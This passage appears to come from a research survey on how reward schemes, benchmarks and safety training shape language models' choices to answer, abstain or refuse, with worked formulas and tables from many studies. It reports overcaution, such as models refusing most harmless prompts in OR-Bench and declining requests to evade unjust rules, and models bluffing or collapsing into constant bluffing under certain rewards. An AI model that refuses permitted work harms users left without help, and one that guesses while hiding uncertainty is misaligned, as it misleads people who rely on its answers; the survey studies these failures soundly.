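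If preference tuning taught models to bluff, they would probably answer more questions when they should abstain. Moon tested their decisions on 1,000 short factual questions, with a prompt that told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%. The scores in the table give 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The shares of right and wrong answers are approximate because they are derived from Moon's rounded scores and abstention rates.

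| Model | Rise in overconfidence | Average score | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 0.078 | −0.79 → −0.28 | 48% → 70% | 19% → 16% | 33% → 14% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.135 | −0.92 → −0.80 | 3% → 3% | 50% → 53% | 47% → 44% |
| Tulu 3 | 0.064 | −0.58 → −0.42 | 5% → 6% | 57% → 60% | 38% → 34% |
| SmolLM3 | 0.094 | −1.08 → −0.94 | 7% → 12% | 43% → 42% | 50% → 46% |

Every model became more overconfident on the multiple-choice questions and scored better on the short ones. All the scores remained negative, so each model would still have done better by abstaining on every question. But wrong answers became rarer in all four cases. OLMo 3 gave about 4 fewer right answers and about 18 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 abstained about as often as before and got more of their answers right.

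These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that preference tuning simply causes bluffing. The tuned models did assign higher probabilities to their answers, and Leng and colleagues' reward models did give higher scores to confident statements. But neither finding shows how a model chooses between answering and abstaining, because a model can sound surer, or have sharper probabilities, without lowering the level of certainty it requires to answer.

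Moon's comparison also has limits. He observed training stages that developers had already built, so he couldn't vary the ratings alone. The four recipes aren't independent either, because OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 share nearly the same later training and the preference data for all four come from only two sources.

The abstention counts are also uncertain. A grading model classified the replies, and for three of the four models it counted many as abstentions that didn't openly decline to answer. Under a stricter rule that requires a phrase such as "I don't know" in the first sentence, OLMo 3's abstention rate still rose, from 36% to 73%. The other three models almost never abstained by that rule, before or after preference tuning, so SmolLM3's apparent rise from 7% to 12% may reflect vaguer replies.

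Preference tuning may also have made OLMo 3 better at following the instruction to abstain without changing how it weighs errors. Moon found that changing the threshold in the prompt had little effect on the models' abstentions. This is easier to explain if the models respond in a general way to being told to abstain than if they calculate costs.

Bluffing could still have increased in ordinary conversations, where no such instruction appears. On a subset of 500 questions with no rule in the prompt, the released versions of the four models, which had further training after preference tuning, abstained 5% of the time on average, compared with 4% across all the versions Moon tested. These results show no sign that the later stages reduced abstention, but the fine-tuned models abstained so rarely that the rate could hardly have fallen much further.

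## How scored training and benchmarks reward guessing or abstaining

The simplest scoring scheme for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. With V = 1 and L = C = 0, the correctness threshold is 0, so any guess that might be correct has a higher expected score than abstaining.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method, uses these scores to update the model. The model responds to the same problem several times, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a group of eight contains two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The average score is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above it. Wrong answers and abstentions are each 0.25 below it, so training discourages them equally.

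If none of the eight responses is correct, they all score 0, and the group has no direct effect on abstention. Binary scoring therefore removes abstentions mainly on problems that the model can sometimes solve. But an update on one problem usually changes the model's behaviour on others, so the model can also start to abstain less on problems it can't solve.

In an early phase of their work, Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and two smaller models with binary rewards and, separately, with rewards that penalize errors. They tested both versions of each model on two sets of factual questions, at thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80, using a score that penalized errors. The binary version scored lower in all six comparisons. On trivia questions, Qwen3-14B averaged about −0.13 points per question after binary training and 0.03 after training with penalties. A model that answered every question and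 got 57% right would also score −0.13.

### Benchmarks as a second incentive

A developer can favour guessing without training on binary scores, by using benchmark accuracy to choose which version of a model to release. This is the second half of Kalai and colleagues' argument. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when unsure and one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher on any benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining, so developers who compete on such benchmarks will tend to prefer it.

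In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential benchmarks, most of them from two public collections. Nine graded each response as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which consist of expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's changes to a program fix a bug. The exception was WildBench, where an AI grader rates responses to everyday requests on a ten-point scale. Even its rubric might score an abstention lower than a fair response that contains made-up facts.

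Guessing can change a model's ranking. If a model doesn't know the answers to 20 out of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, guessing instead of abstaining adds about 5 percentage points to its accuracy, which is often more than the gap between competing models.

Anyone can confirm the incentive by reading the public scoring rules, but its effect on released models is an inference. Kalai and colleagues have no records of how any company chose between candidate versions, or of how much those versions differed in abstention. A single choice could have a small effect. If the abstention rates of ten candidates had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, picking the candidate that abstains least would give a rate only about 1.5 points below their average. Repeated choices would add up, and the effect would be larger if developers also used benchmarks to choose their training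 data and rewards.

A low abstention rate does not confirm the argument either. It can also result from imitating web text or from fine-tuning on examples in which every question has an answer. Developers also test their models for made-up facts, which tends to raise the abstention rate. Measuring the effect of selection requires knowing how often the rejected versions abstained.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

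If binary rewards discourage abstention, models trained to reason through mathematics and programming problems should abstain less than the models they started from. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect with *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions have no good answer because the answer is unknown, essential information is missing, or the premise is false. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention also fell in mathematics and science, which such training emphasizes.

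This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because some of the reasoning models had no reinforcement learning of their own. Developers made them by fine-tuning a chat model on a stronger model's worked solutions. These models could have learned to answer everything by imitating solutions that always end in an answer.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested reinforcement learning more directly and found that it made models less likely to decline unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the training set, and rewarding abstention only on them, restored the models' tendency to decline them.

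Neither result shows that the models gave errors less weight. A model trained only on solvable problems may come to expect that every problem has a solution. It would then be too confident about unanswerable problems and would answer them even if its threshold for answering had not changed. Song and colleagues' remedy would help whether training had changed the model's confidence or its threshold.

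The effect also has exceptions. In Moon's study, the released models abstained about as rarely as their earlier versions. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) saw the opposite failure when a model trained with GRPO ended up answering "Unknown" every time on one of their two logic tasks.

### Rewards with three outcomes

A developer who wants a threshold above 0 has to score abstentions better than errors. Mohamadi and colleagues do this with Reinforced Hesitation, a method that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for an error. They trained a separate copy of the model for each value of L, and the prompt always allowed the model to abstain.

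Their first experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on 80,000 logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. With L = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With L = 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. It had learned to abstain selectively rather than at random.

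They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows three of the five versions. The last two columns give points per 100 problems if each error loses 1 or 10 points.

| L in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
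| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A benchmark that counted only correct answers would rank the first version highest, by one percentage point, although it makes nearly twice as many errors as the second. The third version is better than the second only if the penalty for an error is more than about 7 points. Each of these versions does best at a penalty close to the one it trained with, as expected if training gave each a different cost weight. Across all five versions, however, only three scored highest at their own penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also picked the training checkpoints using the same validation problems, which may inflate the results slightly.

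### One model for several penalties

Because training a separate copy for every penalty takes a lot of compute, Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH with a penalty that varied between problems and was stated in the prompt. As the stated penalty rose from 0 to 10, this model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separate copies. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the varying penalties, did slightly better.

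Terven and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen3-14B. Each prompt stated a threshold t, and the model scored 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for an error and 0 for abstaining. They trained the model on 504 trivia questions with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. They tested it at 0.65 and 0.85 so that it could not repeat what it had learned for a particular number.

Before training, the model answered 79% of the test questions when given the threshold, and 43% of its answers were wrong. After training at all three thresholds on each question, it answered 28%, and 22% of its answers were wrong. For every 100 questions, the trained model gave about 24 fewer correct answers and 28 fewer wrong ones.

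A control model received the same prompts, but its rewards always used t = 0.75. It answered 46% of the questions and got 31% of those wrong. The model with matching rewards scored higher on average, but the difference changed sign between training runs, and its confidence interval included zero. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by about 2 percentage points in both models. The penalties made Qwen3-14B far more cautious, but there is no clear evidence that matching the rewards to the prompts taught it to adjust its caution to the stated threshold.

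On the NQ-Open questions, all the versions trained this way scored below a model that always abstains.

Part of the difficulty may come from how GRPO compares responses. If all eight responses in a group are answers, each correct one earns 1 − t and each wrong one earns −t, so subtracting the group's average removes t. For example, in a group with four right and four wrong answers, a correct answer is 0.5 above the average whether t is 0.60 or 0.90. Training on such a group can make the model more accurate, but only groups that mix answers with abstentions provide information about how sure it should be before answering.

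### When the size of the reward hardly matters

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 0.5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used this method to retrain three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions from three factual datasets. The abstentions under the default rewards were well placed, since the starting models had been wrong on about 84% of the questions that the trained models declined.

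Zhang, Wang and colleagues then repeated the training with different rewards for abstaining. The table shows their results averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Reward for abstaining | Correctness threshold | Cost weight in the reward | Coverage | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 55.4% | 27.3% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 55.8% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 55.4% | 28.1% |

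Average coverage stayed almost the same when the cost weight in the reward rose ninefold. In some combinations, coverage rose when it should have fallen. Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of the questions in PopQA, a set that includes many obscure subjects, when abstaining lost half a point, and 46% when abstaining earned half a point.

One possible cause is that the original version of GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an abstention scores 0 and an error scores −L. In a group with seven abstentions and one error, the average is −L/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33L, so the error's value becomes −2.65, whatever L is. In a group with seven abstentions and one correct answer, the correct answer's value is +2.65. The two effects balance when the model is right half the time, so the effective threshold is 0.5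 even if the developer chose L = 10.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for groups dominated by abstentions. Groups with all three outcomes still preserve some information about reward size, so the division may not fully explain the flat coverage in the table. Terven and colleagues left the division out of their training.

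### A critical penalty

Removing the division doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the threshold in its reward. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school arithmetic problems without the division, using the same three rewards as Reinforced Hesitation (1, 0 and −L). The following analysis of a training step adapts theirs to abstention.

1. The model gives eight responses to a problem. It answers with probability h, and each answer is correct with probability p.
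2. An answer earns p(1 + L) − L on average, and an abstention earns 0.
3. Training subtracts the group's average from each score and makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.
4. The expected push towards answering is then proportional to **h(1 − h) × [p(1 + L) − L]**.

The term in square brackets is positive when p is above L/(1 + L), the usual threshold. The factor h(1 − h) scales the update. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.02 when it answers 98% of the time. A model that rarely abstains therefore changes slowly at first, then faster as its responses become more mixed. Once it always abstains, the factor is 0 and training on that problem stops.

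Before training, the model abstained on 2% of the test problems and was right 70.1% of the time when it answered (p = 0.701). If one treats all the problems as equally hard, training switches from favoring answers to favoring abstention when the penalty for a wrong answer, L, rises above p/(1 − p), which is 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below this value.

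| Error penalty L | Threshold in the reward | Training runs | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more |

As predicted, the model kept answering when the penalty was below 2.34. It also kept answering at 2.9, so it switched to abstaining somewhere between 2.9 and 9.4. The switch is hard to locate more precisely with one or two runs at each penalty.

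The model kept answering at the penalty of 2.9 because its accuracy when answering rose past the required 75% within 40 steps, while answers were still common. Choosing problems better doesn't explain the rise, since accuracy rose by a similar amount at the lowest penalty, where the model hardly abstained. At a penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, well short of the required 90%. Answers then disappeared from the training samples between steps 40 and 80, and the model had no more chances to improve. In Bottman and Oblomkov's account, the outcome depends on whether the model's answers improve enough before it stops giving them.

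### Why the learned threshold differs from the rewarded one

The model did not follow the correctness threshold. At a penalty of 9.4, it should have answered any problem it was more than 90% likely to solve, but it abstained even on problems it had solved eight times out of eight before training. At the lower penalties, it answered most of the problems on which it should have abstained. Training had made it more likely to answer or to abstain across all problems, with only a slight distinction between them. At a penalty of 2.9, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had previously solved at most five times out of eight, and on 1% of the others.

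As an invented example, suppose a model solves easy problems 95% of the time and hard ones 45% of the time, and sees equal numbers of each. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. Answering then gains 0.8 points on average on an easy problem and loses 1.2 on a hard one, so the model would score best by answering only the easy problems. But if each training step changes its readiness to answer equally on all problems, the losses outweigh the gains, and the model drifts towards abstaining on everything.

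Bottman and Oblomkov found this kind of sharing in other tasks. They measured how strongly an update on one kind of item changed the model's verdict on another kind, on a scale where 1 means the update changes both verdicts equally. The values ranged from about 0.9 to 1.03 in models that judged logical conclusions or computer programs. They didn't measure this effect for arithmetic, so the explanation is less certain there.

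The penalty for departing from the original model could also make the learned threshold differ from the rewarded one, as it can in preference tuning. But its strength in these runs was only 0.001, which under the formula for preference tuning would have moved the threshold by about a tenth of a percentage point.

The race may also explain an odd result in Reinforced Hesitation. With L = 10, the model's abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300, while its rate on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning where to abstain. On Bottman and Oblomkov's account, the model still answered enough easy puzzles to get better at them and start earning points again. With L = 20, the model abstained on everything and did not recover.

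The arithmetic runs had no control for the effect of improvement, but Bottman and Oblomkov included one in a logic task. A model decided whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. It received a guaranteed reward for saying that the conclusion followed, even without a proof, so the safe choice was to bluff rather than abstain. It could get a larger reward by correctly saying that the conclusion did not follow, but only with supporting work that a program could check.

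In the control runs, honest answers were rewarded at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The average reward at the start was therefore the same as with real checks, but better work could not increase it. In nine matched pairs of runs below the critical payoff, every control run ended in almost constant bluffing. With real checks, five runs stayed mostly honest, two ended in between and two collapsed into bluffing. Since the initial incentives were equal, the opportunity to improve explains the difference.

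Reinforcement learning changed the models' choices but left most of the information behind those choices in place. Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activity to tell which conclusions followed from the rules. In the ten collapsed versions of that model, the classifier still separated the conclusions that followed from those that didn't well, scoring 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

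### Too many abstentions, or none

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found both extremes with a single reward scheme. They gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and a varying reward for "I don't know". For one task, they added an option to abstain to MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Without that option, Granite-3.3-2B was right 46.8% of the time and Qwen3-4B 67.5%.

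| Reward for abstaining | Correctness threshold | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstentions jumped from 7% to 78% when the threshold passed its average accuracy. Qwen, whose average accuracy stayed above the threshold throughout, never collapsed into abstaining. This fits Bottman and Oblomkov's critical penalty, although Jha and colleagues did not set out to test it. Their test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but Granite's jump is far too large to be chance.

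With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Qwen's errors fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%.

On the MATH problems, where the model had to write its own answer, Granite instead abstained too rarely. Before training, it said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, even though the prompt invited it to. With eight responses per problem, only about 1 group in 400 would contain an abstention, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. Because training had hardly ever compared an error with an abstention, this result is little evidence that Granite gave errors very little weight.

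Jha and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning Granite on examples that included "I don't know" before reinforcement learning. In one version, "I don't know" was the answer to questions the model had got wrong. Abstention then rose with the reward for it, from 5% at −0.95 to 44% at −0.5 and 96% at 0. But the fine-tuning reduced accuracy. At −0.95, where Granite still answered nearly everything, it got only about a quarter of the problems right, compared with half before any training.

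Examples can therefore determine whether a later reward has any effect. They can also make a collapse more likely by lowering the model's accuracy, so that it falls below the critical point sooner.

### From rewards to commercial models

When researchers changed the rewards in these experiments, the balance between errors and abstentions also changed. The clearest case is Reinforced Hesitation, where the separate copies started out the same and were trained nearly identically apart from the penalty. These results show that rewards can create an implicit cost weight or change an existing one. However, the models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the tasks had short answers that a program could check.

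Inferring a model's rewards from its behaviour is much harder. Under TruthRL, rewards with cost weights of 1/3 and 3 produced almost the same coverage. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task, the same reward produced different behaviour depending on the model's earlier training. Three runs that used this reward from the start ended 20 to 47% honest. Three others started from a model already trained on a scheme that rewarded only checked answers, and they ended 78 to 82% honest.

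A commercial model that abstains below 50% confidence might therefore have been trained with a penalty for wrong answers equal to the reward for right ones. It might also have been trained with a much larger penalty, whose size stopped mattering when GRPO rescaled the scores, or it might have learned the behavior from its fine-tuning examples. A researcher could not distinguish these histories from the model's answers alone, and would need the developer's reward settings and the model versions from before and after each training stage.

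## How harm and over-refusal are weighed in safety training

A program can check an arithmetic answer, but not whether a reply about household chemicals will help someone hurt people. Safety training therefore has no ready-made score that requires developers to state how much weight they give to harm, H, and to a needless refusal, R. These weights still determine how likely harm must be before refusing is the better choice. Developers set them implicitly, mainly through the mix of training examples and the way they combine rewards for helpfulness and safety.

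### The mix of examples

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate sets of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a single preference model on both. As with Elkan's rebalanced data, the proportions of the two sets can act as a cost weight, even if nobody chose it.

Suppose 40 training requests contain the word "kill". Thirty come from the safety data and are refused, and ten come from general data and are answered. A model that relied only on this word would minimize log loss by refusing 75% of the time. It would refuse a question about how to kill a Python process at the same rate. If the developer added 50 harmless requests containing the word, the loss-minimizing refusal rate would fall to 33%, even though the developer's view of harm had not changed. A model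 that could tell the two kinds of request apart would refuse the same 30 under either mix.

Raters add their own weights when they judge helpfulness and safety in a single choice. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, found that raters agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged the two separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. One plausible reason is that raters differ on how much risk to accept for more help, and a single choice mixes that view with their judgement of how helpful and safe each response is.

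### A price on harm that changes during training

Dai and colleagues used the separate judgements to train two models. A reward model scores how helpful a response is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is, with positive scores for unsafe responses and negative scores for safe ones. The language model's training then has the following objective:

**maximize J_R, subject to J_C ≤ 0**

J_R is the average helpfulness reward, and J_C is the average cost plus a margin, d, which the developer sets to make the limit stricter or looser. To turn this into something a training program can work on, Dai and colleagues rewrite it with a multiplier, λ, that can't be negative:

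**min over the model, max over λ, of −J_R + λJ_C**

The multiplier λ sets how heavily harm counts against reward. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −3. The answer gains 4 points of reward over the refusal but adds 5 points of cost, so training favours it only when λ is below 0.8.

Training alternates between the language model and the multiplier:

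1. The language model responds to a batch of prompts, and the two scoring models give each response a reward and a cost.
2. If J_C is above 0, λ rises. If it is below 0, λ falls.
3. Training makes responses more likely if they have a high reward after subtracting λ times their cost.
4. The process repeats with the updated language model.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies a similar process to models that also take images, gives an explicit rule for the second step:

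**ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × J_C**

Here α sets the step size. With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, a J_C of 2 raises λ to 1.22. If J_C is then 1, λ rises to about 1.38. If J_C then falls to −1, λ drops to about 1.20.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also divides the whole training loss by 1 + λ. Helpfulness then gets a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and harm gets λ/(1 + λ). The weights are equal at λ = 1, and at λ = 4 helpfulness gets 20% and harm 80%. Without this division, raising λ to put more weight on harm would also make every training step larger.

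In Safe RLHF, the weight on harm, λ, depends on both the limit the developer chooses and the training prompts. Suppose d is 0 and the model's average cost is −1 on ordinary prompts and 2 on prompts that try to provoke harmful replies. If 20% of the batch is provocative, J_C is −0.4 and λ falls. If half of it is, J_C is 0.5 and λ rises. Adding provocative prompts to find weaknesses therefore also raises the weight on harm for every other request, at least until the model improves.

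We can't read λ as the ratio H/R, because both scores come mostly from comparisons, which don't record how much worse one response is than another. The multiplier λ is also used only during training, and the finished model keeps only the habits λ produced.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, adding new provocative prompts from the second round on. According to human raters, harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness ratings also rose. They also compared the first round with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the changing multiplier when GPT-4 judged the responses. These results are good evidence that the choice of weight matters, but weaker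 evidence about over-refusal, because a helpfulness rating averages over all kinds of prompts and doesn't show how many harmless ones a model refused.

A limit on average cost can also let harmful responses through. If 90 responses have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though a tenth of the responses are harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method applies the trade-off while the model is generating text, so a developer could change the weight on cost without retraining the model.

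### Rules and safe completions

Developers can also make the weights explicit. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method in which a language model checks each reply for features such as an apology or a judgmental tone. Each feature has a numerical weight, and the method adds the weighted total to an ordinary helpfulness reward. The weights apply to features of the reply, not to what a user might do with it.

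OpenAI's later method, safe completions, adds partial answers to the choice between answering and refusing, and changes how training weighs harm against helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues describe a reward that penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity. It gives credit for doing what the user asked and for indirect help, such as a safer alternative. A partial answer can therefore score higher than both a full answer and a refusal.

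In an invented example, let q be the probability that a user means harm.

| Response | Value to a harmless user | Harm if the user means harm | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10 | 100 | 10 − 110q |
| General answer without details | 6 | 10 | 6 − 16q |
| Refusal with a pointer to help | 1 | 0 | 1 − q |

If the model can only answer in full or refuse, it should refuse when q is above about 8%. If it can also give a general answer, it should answer in full up to about 4%, give the general answer from there to 33%, and refuse above that. A user with a 20% chance of meaning harm now gets a general answer instead of a refusal, although H and R haven't changed. A user with a 6% chance gets a general answer instead of a full one, a change that wouldn't show up in a count of refusals.

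Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5, trained with safe completions, was safer than o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Its remaining failures were less severe, and its answers were more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI's controlled experiments gave results in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

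### What developers write and what models do

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (Askell and Carlsmith) says that the risks of over-caution are as real as the risks of doing harm. It lists familiar failures, such as citing unlikely harms to refuse a reasonable request or assuming bad intent on thin evidence. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, told models to assume the best intentions, and the 2025 version kept a section with that heading. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the first Model Spec's example of a shop owner who asks about popular shoplifting methods. OpenAI wanted the model to answer, and treated any misuse by a thief as a matter for its usage policies.

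These documents set R above zero but, again, give no numbers. They also describe what the developers intend, so we need tests to find out what the models do.

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 harmful questions for contrast, most of them made by changing a few words in a harmless one. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions with its original system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) and 14% without it. GPT-4 refused only 6.4% of them, but it refused more than half of the privacy questions about fictional characters.

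OR-Bench is larger. Cui and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests into 80,000 harmless ones, and kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. A harder subset contains about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 60% of the subset's prompts on deception and harassment, and Claude 3 Opus refused nearly all of them. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 prompts from these two categories, and it refused 12%.

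This decline is consistent with what Anthropic says it wants, but it began before Anthropic published its current constitution in 2026. The studies used different judges, and the models' training data may have included a public benchmark.

Recent models do much worse on a different set of requests. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model configurations from seven families to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. One user was a journalist under authoritarian censorship. The models declined 75.4% of the requests. Their responses engaged with the reasons against the rule in 57.5% of cases, so they must have refused some requests despite noticing those reasons.

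Whether these refusals count as over-refusals depends on one's view of the rules. Pattison and colleagues used a language model to write the cases and removed those in which a reasonable person might defend the rule. But each user asked how to break the rule rather than how to challenge it, and a model that can't verify the user's story may have reason to be cautious. The result shows that a model can do well on harmless questions that contain alarming words and still refuse requests that many people would help with.

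Safety training can also make the answers a model does give less helpful, which refusal rates don't measure. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared the helpfulness of models with and without safety training on harmless but sensitive requests. On XSTest and the main OR-Bench set, much of the loss in helpfulness remained even where the two versions refused about equally often. The safety-trained versions tended to give less practical and less complete answers. The loss was usually larger in other languages than in English, and in many cases the protection against harmful replies was weaker too. A developer who set R by counting English refusals would therefore underestimate how much helpfulness users lose to caution.

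### Telling requests apart and being ready to refuse

A model might refuse many harmless requests because it is cautious or because it can't tell them from harmful ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two causes.

Imagine that a model gives each request a score for how harmful it looks, and refuses when the score is above a threshold, c. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of harmful requests follow one centred further up, at d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The value of d′ measures sensitivity, or how well the model tells the two groups apart, and a lower c means a greater readiness to refuse. We can calculate sensitivity from two refusal rates:

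**d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)**

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The threshold also implies a cost ratio. A request with a score of exactly c is exp(d′c − d′²/2) times as likely to come from the harmful group as from the harmless one, before we take into account how common each group is. If 1% of requests are harmful, the odds of harm are this number divided by 99. A model that minimizes expected cost should be indifferent when those odds equal R/H, which gives

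**H/R = 99/exp(d′c − d′²/2)**

The table applies this to a model with d′ = 2.

| Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Implied H/R |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 13 |
| 7% | 31% | 36 |
| 16% | 16% | 99 |
| 31% | 7% | 269 |
| 50% | 2% | about 730 |

Changing the weight on harm moves the model up or down this table. The model needs better sensitivity to improve in both columns at once. With d′ = 3, a model that refused 16% of harmless requests would answer only 2% of harmful ones.

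Cui and colleagues published both kinds of refusal rate for several models from 2024. The last column of the table below adds the sensitivity calculated from the formula.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused (hard set) | Toxic prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% | 99.4% | 1.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | 98.1% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.7% | 96.5% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.7% | 78.7% | 1.1 |
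| Mistral Large | 9.7% | 72.8% | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (last version) | 12.7% | 62.1% | 1.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the same share of harmless prompts, but GPT-4 Turbo refused far more toxic ones. Over-refusal rates alone would make them look equally cautious. The low values for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro partly reflect how Cui and colleagues built the hard set. They chose prompts that leading models had refused, so it contains the ones those models were most likely to refuse by mistake. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B also voted on which prompts were safe.

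Cui and colleagues then gave some of the models a system prompt that told them to be helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and about 55 points on harmless ones. Its d′ stayed at about 1.4, as we would expect if the instruction changed only its readiness to refuse. Mistral Large's refusal rate rose by about 20 points on toxic prompts and only 10 points on harmless ones. This raised its d′ from 1.9 to about 2.3, which means the instruction also made its refusals better at separating toxic prompts from harmless ones.

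### Two correlations

Among the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rates put the models in the same order. Cui and colleagues conclude that most models simply gain safety in exchange for more over-refusal.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* seems to contradict this. Its audit of 21 models with downloadable weights found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance. If caution reliably made models safer, this correlation should have been strongly negative.

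Signal detection theory is consistent with both results. If all models had the same sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and differed only in how readily they refused, the correlation in OR-Bench would be 1. If they differed only in sensitivity, with each refusal threshold halfway between harmful and harmless requests, the more sensitive models would refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, and the correlation would be −1. Real models differ in both respects, and the correlation across a collection of them depends on which difference is larger, so it doesn't describe the choice facing any single developer.

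The audit covered a wide range of abilities, including small models built for particular regions.

| Model in the audit | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
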